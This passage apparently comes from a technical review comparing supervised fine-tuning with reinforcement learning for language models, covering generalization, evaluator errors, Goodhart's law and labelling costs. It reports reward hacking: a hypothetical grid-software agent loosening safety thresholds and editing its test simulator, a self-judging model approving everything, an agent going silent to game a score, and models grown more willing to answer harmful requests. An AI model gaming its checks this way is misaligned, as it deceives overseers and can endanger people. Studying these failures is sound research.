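Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained the base model Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from a larger model, using only solutions with the right final answer. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of much better mathematics but small gains or losses in other subjects. After eight passes, the model had improved on the base model in other subjects too. Its score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions.

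With the number of updates fixed, repeating a smaller set of problems worked better than covering more problems once. Eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Solution quality also mattered, as training on lower-quality solutions from a collection called NuminaMath left the model worse than the base model, at 20.4% on programming and 38.4% on science.

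Training on long solutions to a toy arithmetic game was enough to raise the programming score to 43.8% and the science score to 53.0%. Ren and colleagues infer that the model picked up general habits such as checking a result and backtracking. Smaller models tended to copy the length of the solutions without gaining the skill. Training on long reasoning also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes".

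### Giving both methods the same amount of data

Reinforcement learning samples several answers to each problem, while SFT often gets only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether the number of answers explains the difference in results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on about 17,400 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. This raised the model's average score from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve sets of questions outside mathematics, in areas such as science, planning and common sense.

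The SFT runs used the same problems. The answers came either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the Qwen2.5-7B model that had just been through reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues matched the quantity of data in four ways:

1. One correct answer to every problem for which they could find one, or about 15,000 answers.
2. One correct answer to every problem that the model had solved at least once during reinforcement learning, or about 10,000.
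3. As many correct answers to each problem as the model had written during reinforcement learning, or 39,623 in total.
4. As many answers of any kind as in reinforcement learning, which meant adding 98,641 wrong ones, for about 138,000 in total.

In mathematics, SFT kept up with reinforcement learning even with one answer per problem. Outside mathematics, it fell well short with one answer per problem, came close with 39,623 correct answers, and caught up when trained on all 138,000. The averages for the datasets of about 15,000 and about 138,000 answers were as follows.

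| Training | Source of the answers | Number of answers | Average outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | The model itself | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT | Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT | RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT | 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT | Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT | RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
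| SFT | 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

Nearly 100,000 wrong answers helped, which is surprising because SFT trains the model to reproduce them in full. The researchers argue that they helped because most of the reasoning in them was sound. Two AI judges rated the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 82% and 91% of a sample. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with new correct ones did not raise the average, which was 43.4 afterward.

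Training on more text worked better than training longer on the same text. Three passes through the 39,623 correct answers took nearly as much computing as one pass through all 138,000, but gave a lower average. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of new text to rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in each answer and found 138 methods, most of them uncommon. A dataset with one answer per problem covered 101 of them, and one with eight covered 132. Models trained on the larger datasets used the rare methods more often on questions outside mathematics, and solved more questions with them.

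The mixed dataset's 0.6-point lead over reinforcement learning is too small to count as a win. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, which doesn't include variation between training runs. The best share of data from the RL-trained model also changed with the setting, from 70% in the small dataset to 90% in the large one. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B, a half-and-half mixture scored highest at 42.6, against 42.5 for reinforcement learning.

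The averages may also reflect how the models format their answers. Two of the twelve tests account for about three quarters of the gap between reinforcement learning and SFT on one answer per problem from the RL-trained model. One of them, MMLU-Pro, has ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, the model scored 1.1%, which suggests that the scoring program often could not extract an answer. If so, SFT on more data improved scores partly by teaching the model to format its answers correctly.

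### Where the good demonstrations came from

Most of the answers in the best dataset came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. With the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B, the stronger model, SFT was seven points behind. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can copy what reinforcement learning produces, but not that a developer could have skipped reinforcement learning, because somebody had to run it to get the demonstrations.

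The other evidence has the same limitation. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with reinforcement learning on each task. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their teacher with DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained with reinforcement learning.

Hou and colleagues also used an evaluator to help select the demonstrations. Their checker separated right answers from wrong ones, and they took the number of correct answers per problem from the reinforcement learning run's records. In terms of Swamy and colleagues' puzzle about information, the text that SFT copied already contained the checker's information.

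To separate the two explanations, a developer could sample answers from the original base model, select them with the same checker and train on as many as reinforcement learning used. If SFT still caught up, the repeated cycle of sampling and updating would be unnecessary, but the checker would still be needed. Hou and colleagues used no answers from the base model.

Their result still counts against the slogan. If the SFT loss itself made models memorise, no choice of demonstrations would have closed the gap. The result also has a practical use, because one run of reinforcement learning can supply demonstrations for other models. In the Sokoban experiments, the Qwen3-8B model taught two models from different families. Answers from a model close to the learner work better, which also helps to explain the interest in on-policy distillation, where a teacher model scores the learner's own text.

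Copying the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning does not always recover the full benefit of that training. In *No Labels, No Problem*, Marsili and Gkioxari (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to write short programs that answer questions about images, with an AI judge supplying most of the score. They then fine-tuned the original Qwen3-8B on the highest-scoring outputs from that training. The copy scored 38.3% on a test of three-dimensional reasoning, against 44.0% for the reinforcement-trained model, and 64.5% against 69.5% on a second spatial test. The first test has only 100 questions, so the gap there is about six questions. The copy also learned only from high-scoring outputs, whereas the full dataset of Hou and colleagues included the failures.

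### What scoring adds to perfect demonstrations

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) avoided the problem of sourcing demonstrations by generating them with a program. They built 1,877 tasks in which a model diagnoses a faulty set-up for training a neural network. Because the program creates each fault, it has the answer and can write a perfect demonstration. A checker gives partial credit for naming the fault, calculating quantities such as the true batch size, and correcting the settings.

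In a pilot with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 15 steps of reinforcement learning changed almost nothing, while one pass through 1,200 demonstrations nearly solved the tasks. So before the main experiment, the researchers put a revised question in writing: what does reinforcement learning add after SFT? They also fixed the statistical tests in advance and set aside a group of tasks with altered wording and parameters. The average scores, out of 1, were as follows.

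| Training | Hard tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning, 60 steps | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning, 60 steps | 0.830 | 0.858 |

On the 180 hard tasks chosen for the main test, reinforcement learning added 0.22 points out of 100 to the SFT score. The 95% interval runs from −0.06 to +0.51, so the true effect could be zero. On the altered tasks it added 0.33 points, with an interval from +0.02 to +0.68. SFT alone had scored about 17 points below the maximum on the hard tasks, so a larger gain was possible.

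Sagtani and Garg hypothesize that the errors remaining after SFT were too consistent for GRPO to learn much from. GRPO learns nothing from groups of answers with equal scores, and of the 160 hard tasks without a perfect score, 95 got the same score on all three test answers. The researchers predict that reinforcement learning would add more where a model sometimes gets a task right and sometimes wrong.

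The result comes from conditions that strongly favour demonstrations. The researchers used one 3-billion-parameter model and trained it once per method. Reinforcement learning ran for 60 steps of 16 prompts, or 960 prompts, which is less than one pass through the 1,200 training tasks, while SFT made two passes. The demonstrations contained no errors and nobody had to write them, because the task generator also supplied the answers. Few tasks from other sources offer that. Within these limits, the study supports judging reinforcement learning by what it adds to an SFT model. SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored about 52 points above the base model, but nearly all of that gain came from the demonstrations.

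### The cold-start problem

A model can also learn from demonstrations before it has ever succeeded. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations has only the model's own attempts to learn from. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight answers contains a success only 0.8% of the time. When answers are scored as right or wrong, the model learns nothing from the other groups.

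Taking more samples helps less than this suggests, as Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved. Let *V*(*x*; θ) be the model's expected score on prompt *x*. The gradient of *V*, which sets the direction and size of the update, satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V(x;\theta) \rVert \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\big(\text{std}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]\big)^{2/3}$$

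Here *L* is the length of the answer in tokens, γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights, and the last factor depends on the spread of scores among the model's own answers. With scores of 1 and 0, a model that succeeds half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes the last factor 0.63. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.01, which makes it 0.046. The limit on the second model's gradient is therefore about fourteen times lower, even though that model has far more to learn. The limit applies to the exact gradient, averaged over every possible answer, so even perfect sampling would not overcome it.

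SFT does not have this problem, since its gradient need not shrink until the model reproduces the demonstrations well.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in seven text-generation tasks with GPT-2 and T5-base, two small early language models. In three of the tasks, the pretrained model gave uniformly poor answers to many prompts. Asked to describe a table in one sentence, for example, it often just continued the text of the table. Reinforcement learning barely improved the answers to such prompts, and it did worse relative to SFT on the tasks where they were common. A short period of SFT beforehand solved the problem, but raising the learning rate or encouraging more varied answers did not. On some tasks, SFT on demonstrations for 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the score it reached after SFT on all the prompts.

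Because of the cold-start problem, a model that almost never succeeds needs some demonstrations, but perhaps not many. Lin and colleagues found that their base models rarely earned a positive reward, so they gave them ten steps of SFT before reinforcement learning. A capable base model may need none, as DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero. Developers can also start with problems that the model already solves sometimes.

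Hou and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem that depends on the same condition. They prove that, in a simplified network with one attention layer, SFT learns the common methods in its data and can fail on rare ones, while reinforcement learning learns every correct method equally well. But their network starts out giving every correct method about the same probability, so the theorem doesn't cover the case in which the model must first discover a method it almost never uses.

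### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If reinforcement learning depends on occasional success, it may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) defended this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many.

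Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 92%. Reinforcement learning might raise the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lower it on the second to zero. Average pass@1 would rise from 1% to 45%, while average pass@256 would fall from 92% to 50%. The trained model would be far more useful to someone who asks once, even though it could solve only one of the problems.

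Yue and colleagues also reported that demonstrations from a stronger model can teach a model new patterns of reasoning. On their account, demonstrations expand what a model can do and reinforcement learning makes it more consistent at what it can already do, which is almost the reverse of the usual slogan. But the stronger model must have acquired its abilities somehow, so this does not settle how the best available model can improve.

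Hou and colleagues summarise three replies. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to counting only final answers, since a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they also required correct reasoning, reinforcement learning did extend what the models could solve. *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that much longer training uncovered strategies that the base model could not reach. The models in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) learned to solve problems that require a new combination of known skills, but remained weak on problems that call for a different kind of solution.

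These findings are compatible if the outcome depends on how long training lasts and which problems it uses. A short run on problems that the base model sometimes solves will mostly make it succeed more often. Over a longer run, methods that were once rare can become common enough for the model to combine them with others. The results of Yue and colleagues therefore describe the training runs they examined and do not set a general limit on reinforcement learning. They do show that a higher score on the first attempt does not prove that a model has gained a new ability.

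### A small judge against a large teacher

In some direct comparisons, scoring a model's own answers works better than demonstrations from a much stronger model. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points and avoiding a certain word. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, then judged each answer against the checklist, and the score was the share of items satisfied.

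For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on answers from GPT-OSS-120B, which is six times larger than the judge. They tested both versions on IFEval, 541 prompts with requirements a program can check, and on mathematics, which was absent from the training prompts.

| Training | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 87.6% | 35.7% |
| SFT on the 120B model's answers | 81.9% | 83.6% | 31.8% |
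| Reinforcement learning with the 20B judge | 84.2% | 89.6% | 39.3% |

The lead on IFEval is 2.3 points, which could be chance on a test of that size. The difference in mathematics is more informative, because SFT made the model worse at a subject it was not being trained on. That kind of forgetting depends partly on whose text a model trains on. Dash and colleagues took all their demonstrations from a different model, the kind of source that worked worst for Hou and colleagues. They also describe no attempt to match the number of answers. Their result shows that training with a small judge can work better than training on a large teacher's demonstrations, but not that it would beat well-chosen ones. It also covers only one model and one kind of training task.

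The checklist helped the small judge a good deal. When the 20-billion-parameter model gave a single verdict on the whole answer, the trained model scored 80.8% on IFEval, compared with 84.2% with the checklist, and fell below SFT. Dash and colleagues explain that separate judgments average out some of the judge's errors. A checklist also gives different scores to answers that would all fail a strict test, but this means it rewards incomplete work. With the 120-billion-parameter model as judge, a single verdict did slightly better than the checklist, 85.6% to 85.0%.

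The quality of the judge mattered even with a good checklist. When the untrained Command R7B acted as a fixed judge, 200 steps of reinforcement learning produced no improvement. The researchers also tried having one model write and judge the answers, training both abilities at once. Such a model can raise its score by writing better answers or by judging more leniently. It came to approve almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while its measured reward rose. Training the judge on labelled examples and penalising approval of failed answers prevented the collapse, but the best result was 77.0%, well below the results with separate judges.

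## The case that the evaluator becomes the weak point

A model that copies a demonstrator repeats the demonstrator's mistakes about as often as the demonstrator makes them. Training against an evaluator makes the model more likely to write whatever scores well, including any answers the evaluator overrates. Even if the evaluator rarely makes a particular error on ordinary answers, the answers that trigger it can become most of what the model writes. Critics conclude that developers who train this way no longer need people who write good answers, but do need an evaluator that stays accurate even as training pushes the model to exploit its errors.

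### Copied errors and exploited errors

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible answers, of which 300 are bad. A demonstrator picks among them at random, so 30% of the demonstrations are bad, and a model that copies the demonstrator perfectly also gives a bad answer 30% of the time. An evaluator scores 295 of the bad answers below every good one, but it scores the other five above everything else.

Best-of-n sampling has the model write *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It keeps an overrated answer whenever the samples include at least one of the five, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

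| Answers sampled | Chance of choosing an overrated answer | Chance of choosing any bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Choosing the highest-scoring of five samples removes nearly all the bad answers, because the evaluator recognises most of them. Choosing from many more brings bad answers back. With 1,000 samples, the winner is almost always bad, even though the evaluator misjudges only 0.5% of the possible answers. The average winning score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady improvement. Even if the developer repairs four of the evaluator's five flaws, there is still a 63% chance that 1,000 samples will include an answer it misjudges.

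The direction of an error matters too. If the evaluator underrated five good answers instead, selection would pick another good one, with almost no loss in quality.

Reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring answers and reinforces the ones it finds. If only one answer in a group scores high, it gets a large advantage whether or not the score is correct, and the update makes that answer more common in the next round.

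### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. In the popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. If a score is true quality plus random error, the answers with the highest scores are partly good and partly lucky. When quality and error follow normal distributions with the same spread, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Selecting by score still helps, but less than the scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form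 to deal with because statistics can correct for it.

In extremal Goodhart, a score tracks quality in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. For example, a wind gauge may read too low at speeds above its design range. Reward models have the same weakness on answers unlike those in their training data, and strong optimisation tends to produce such answers.

Causal Goodhart occurs when score and quality are correlated but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

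Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes adversarial Goodhart as unlikely in its experiments because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate an evaluator. It warns that its results might not hold for stronger models.

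Too much optimisation can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, especially its tail. Harm becomes more likely when very large errors are rare but not vanishingly so. The five overrated answers are a crude version of such a tail.

Other evaluators have these problems too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, that every evaluator compresses a complicated goal into a simple score and loses part of it. Human comparisons reduce many values to one number, and an AI judge passes on its own blind spots to the model being trained. A program that checks only the final answer gives a fabricated argument the same score as a valid proof. The hypothesis explains why every evaluator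 has flaws, but not how easily a model will find them during training.

### The search for an unhackable proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for conditions under which raising a proxy score can never lower true quality. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

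where *J* is the policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but harmless, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen.

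This case is no longer harmless once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. They score 0.6 and 0.5 points on the attic-and-bedroom proxy, but the owner would give them 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. If the set of policies allows action probabilities to shift slightly in every direction, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so each reward corresponds to one direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other.

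Developers do not search all policies, but this only partly answers the theorem, which also covers the set of policies that come close to the best proxy score. Skalse's online summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, also includes the set of policies sufficiently close to a given base policy, so penalizing distance from that policy does not restore the guarantee.

A better reply is that the definition is very strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts harmless pairs. For example, a robot rewarded for washing dishes gets no credit for solving climate change, so its reward ranks the two in the wrong order, but this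 is not a practical concern when training the robot.

The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a set of policies with volume. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible texts to continue, so the set of policies it can represent probably has no volume. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite sets without volume, one in which a simplified proxy is safe and one in which it is not. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not show how often training against a flawed proxy goes wrong.

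They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. They also list alternatives to maximising a reward, including imitation. Two of them, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger, later co-wrote *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), whose title describes some of the method's limits as fundamental.

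### Why true quality rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why optimising a proxy often helps at first. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces.

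Training starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one is below 90°, true reward rises too. When training reaches a face, it moves along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower true reward.

Suppose the true direction lies 60° to the left of the proxy's. Each unit step in the proxy's direction then raises true reward by cos 60°, or 0.5. If a face deflects training 40° to the right, each step still raises the proxy by cos 40°, or 0.77. But training now moves at 100° to the true direction, so each step lowers true reward by 0.17.

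Each further face reduces the proxy's gain per step and makes a decline more likely, which suggests a rule for when to stop training. Let θ be the largest angle the developer considers possible between the proxy's direction and the true one, and scale the proxy so that a unit step straight along its direction gains 1. Training should stop when a unit step gains less than sin θ. If θ is 60°, the threshold is 0.87 and training stops at the face in the example. If θ is 30°, the threshold is 0.5 and training can continue, because the true direction is then at most 70° from the new path, so steps along that path still make progress in the true direction.

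In tests on small artificial problems, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented all of these declines, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the problem. It also does not protect a developer who underestimates θ.

### When safe outcomes are rare

A decline in true reward is not necessarily disastrous, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that it would be if the agent were sufficiently capable. Their argument applies to objectives that score outcomes, so it does not cover imitation, whose objective scores the actions themselves.

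In one thought experiment, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the code still passes. An incompetent agent would do little damage, because it could hardly get a code change accepted. The designer could rule out each trick after discovering it, but could not list every trick in advance.

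Their theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain. In the simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability *p*_safe and within the agent's reach with probability *p*_att, all independently. The agent picks whichever attainable outcome has the highest proxy reward. For that outcome to be safe with probability *V*, the proxy must carry at least

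$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[\,V\log_2\frac{V}{p_{\text{safe}}} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-p_{\text{safe}}}\right]$$

bits of information. The part in brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor in front arises because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to identify roughly 1/*p*_att safe ones as alternatives.

How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable and *V* is 90%, the term in brackets is 8.5 bits and the minimum is 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte, which a developer can supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they count the whole future record of the agent's work as one outcome. Specifying a single safe outcome might then take terabytes, and the proxy would need millions or billions of them. Their conclusion therefore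 holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among those a capable agent could bring about.

The first theorem also requires that learning about one outcome reveals little about others, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise. A second theorem allows for generalisation by grouping similar outcomes under one value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum stays large, but they assume that the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. Without that assumption, a large group would often contain an outcome the agent could reach, and the designer would need fewer alternatives.

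### Staying close to a model of people

The usual precaution is to penalise KL divergence from a model that learned from people. But in the example with 1,000 answers, a model that always gives one of the five overrated answers is only ln 200, or 5.3 nats, from the model that copies the demonstrator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the precaution may fail more generally for an advanced system.

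An imitator can't be sure what a trusted person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so a careful one gives some probability to actions the person would never take. Sampling from the imitator rarely produces such an action, but reinforcement learning can make it more common if it scores well. The penalty on the trained policy measures its distance from the imitator, not from the person. If the imitator gives a probability of 0.1% to an action the person would never take, a policy that also takes it 0.1% of the time is at distance zero from the imitator but infinitely far from the person.

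A lasting change of behaviour can also require only a small divergence from the imitator. Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to the hypothesis that the person will, from now on, do whatever maximises the score. A policy that does so diverges from the imitator by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, however long it continues.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Whenever something happens for the first time, some policy earns a nearly maximal score while staying close to the imitator. How close depends mainly on how simple the score and the new event are to describe, not on how safely the demonstrator behaved. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and this happens extremely slowly.

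Real language models are not ideal imitators, so the researchers also ran a small experiment with Mixtral, an open model. They trained an agent built on it to play a teacher, scored it on how positive the student's replies sounded, and gave it a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half marks. Switching to silence used some of the budget, but staying silent used almost none. The result supports the claim that a small KL budget is enough for an agent to learn a simple, unhuman habit, but the experiment does not test the further claim that the highest-scoring policies of advanced agents will be simple.

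As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. If one of the models is right, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and the approach might limit how far a system could surpass people. In 2025, co-author Yoshua Bengio and other colleagues argued for building non-agentic systems instead.

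### Stopping early, and the faults of demonstrators

Developers train for a limited number of steps, usually with a KL penalty, so they do not push scores as high as possible. Marklund and colleagues, by contrast, assume an agent that finds the best possible policy for its proxy. They acknowledge that a deployed model with frozen weights is not explicitly maximising anything, and they leave open the question of when such a model is safe.

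Theory also gives some support to moderate optimisation. In a result they call Goldilocks' law, Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can improve on an untrained policy if the agent optimises it weakly enough. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use a similar model to estimate how far to go. Let *M* be the number of comparisons available for training the reward model, *K* the limit on KL divergence, σ the spread of true quality among answers, and *p* the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain in true quality, Δ, then satisfies

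$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once *K* reaches the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this ceiling. Collecting ten times as many comparisons extends the useful distance by only about 2.3 nats. The proof assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict another's, so it also leaves out most of what a reward model learns by generalising.

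Stopping early works only if the developer knows when to stop. Goldilocks' law shows that a suitable strength of optimisation exists but not what it is, and the rule from Karwowski and colleagues requires a reliable bound on the proxy's error. In the example with 1,000 answers, the best choice is about five samples, but the developer can't tell this from the scores. They would need a separate check on quality, such as having people read some of the winning answers.

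Copying also has faults. In the same example, a perfect copy of the demonstrator gives bad answers 30% of the time, and further copying can't lower that rate. Selection gives bad answers less often than that until about 70 samples. Copying also provides no way to aim for a result that no demonstrator knows how to reach, such as a cure for cancer.

Demonstrations can also carry an evaluator's errors if the evaluator helped to choose them. In the example, rejection sampling that keeps the highest-scoring of 20 answers would train the model on an overrated answer 9.5% of the time. Demonstrations from a teacher that went through reinforcement learning, like most of those in the best dataset of Hou and colleagues, can teach the model to exploit whatever flaws the teacher learned to exploit. The risk comes from selecting strongly by a flawed score, whether during training or while assembling the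 demonstrations beforehand.

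## Is judging answers cheaper than writing them?

People usually argue that scoring saves money because reading an answer is faster than writing one. Published figures confirm that reading is faster, but training by scoring needs many more judgements than training by copying needs demonstrations. It also requires building an evaluator and paying for the computing that produces the answers.

### The price of one judgement and the price of a million

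*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work from OpenAI, estimated the cost of writing and judging answers for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts estimated that an average task takes 404 minutes, which is worth $361 at median wages. An expert who assessed a finished piece of work for the first time needed 109 minutes, or $86. Judging an answer therefore cost about a quarter as much as writing one, but a developer who pays for more than four judgements per task spends more than a written answer would cost.

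*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labellers for InstructGPT wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000. Each ranking covered between four and nine answers. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, so the rankings supplied between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap a good deal, and when OpenAI shuffled them all together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The reinforcement learning then used about 31,000 prompts for which nobody wrote or judged any answers.

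Meta went further in this direction a year later. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 comparisons for every demonstration. Many of Meta's researchers at first preferred demonstrations for their "denser signal". They changed their minds partly after examining 180 examples and finding that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. Meta therefore moved its annotation effort to comparisons. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning was highly effective, "particularly given its cost and time effectiveness".

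Meta published no prices. Lambert estimated that the comparisons cost about $8 million in *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. He had first estimated $20 million because he overlooked that each prompt in the data covers about four turns of conversation. By the lower estimate, each comparison cost only about $5.60, but Meta still spent more in total on judging answers than on writing them, unless each demonstration cost more than $290.

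Comparisons also go out of date. Meta collected them in weekly batches because each new version of its model needed fresh ones. A reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the model it scores starts to write differently. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000 and delivered over six weeks, and says buyers should expect to throw away much of the early data. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contributes to a final model. Demonstrations stay useful longer because they don't have to come from the model in training.

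Many comparisons also contain little information. Among the comparisons Meta paid for, its helpfulness reward model picked the labellers' preferred answer 81% of the time when they had rated it significantly better. When they had rated the difference negligible, the figure was 55%, barely better than a coin toss.

### When a model does the judging

AI judges have made comparisons much cheaper. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues paid crowd-workers about 30 cents a pair to compare 10,000 pairs of answers. They put the cost of a full experiment at $3,150 with human feedback and $70 with language models as judges. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human choices 65% of the time, but GPT-4's choices were too consistent to reproduce what happened with human data, particularly over-optimisation. The researchers got closer by using 13 simulated annotators and reversing a quarter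 of their choices at random.

The gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI comparison costs less than one cent. He describes human data as noisy with little bias, and AI data as the reverse. A developer can average out noise by buying more labels, but more labels from the same biased judge won't remove its bias. On expert work, the automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

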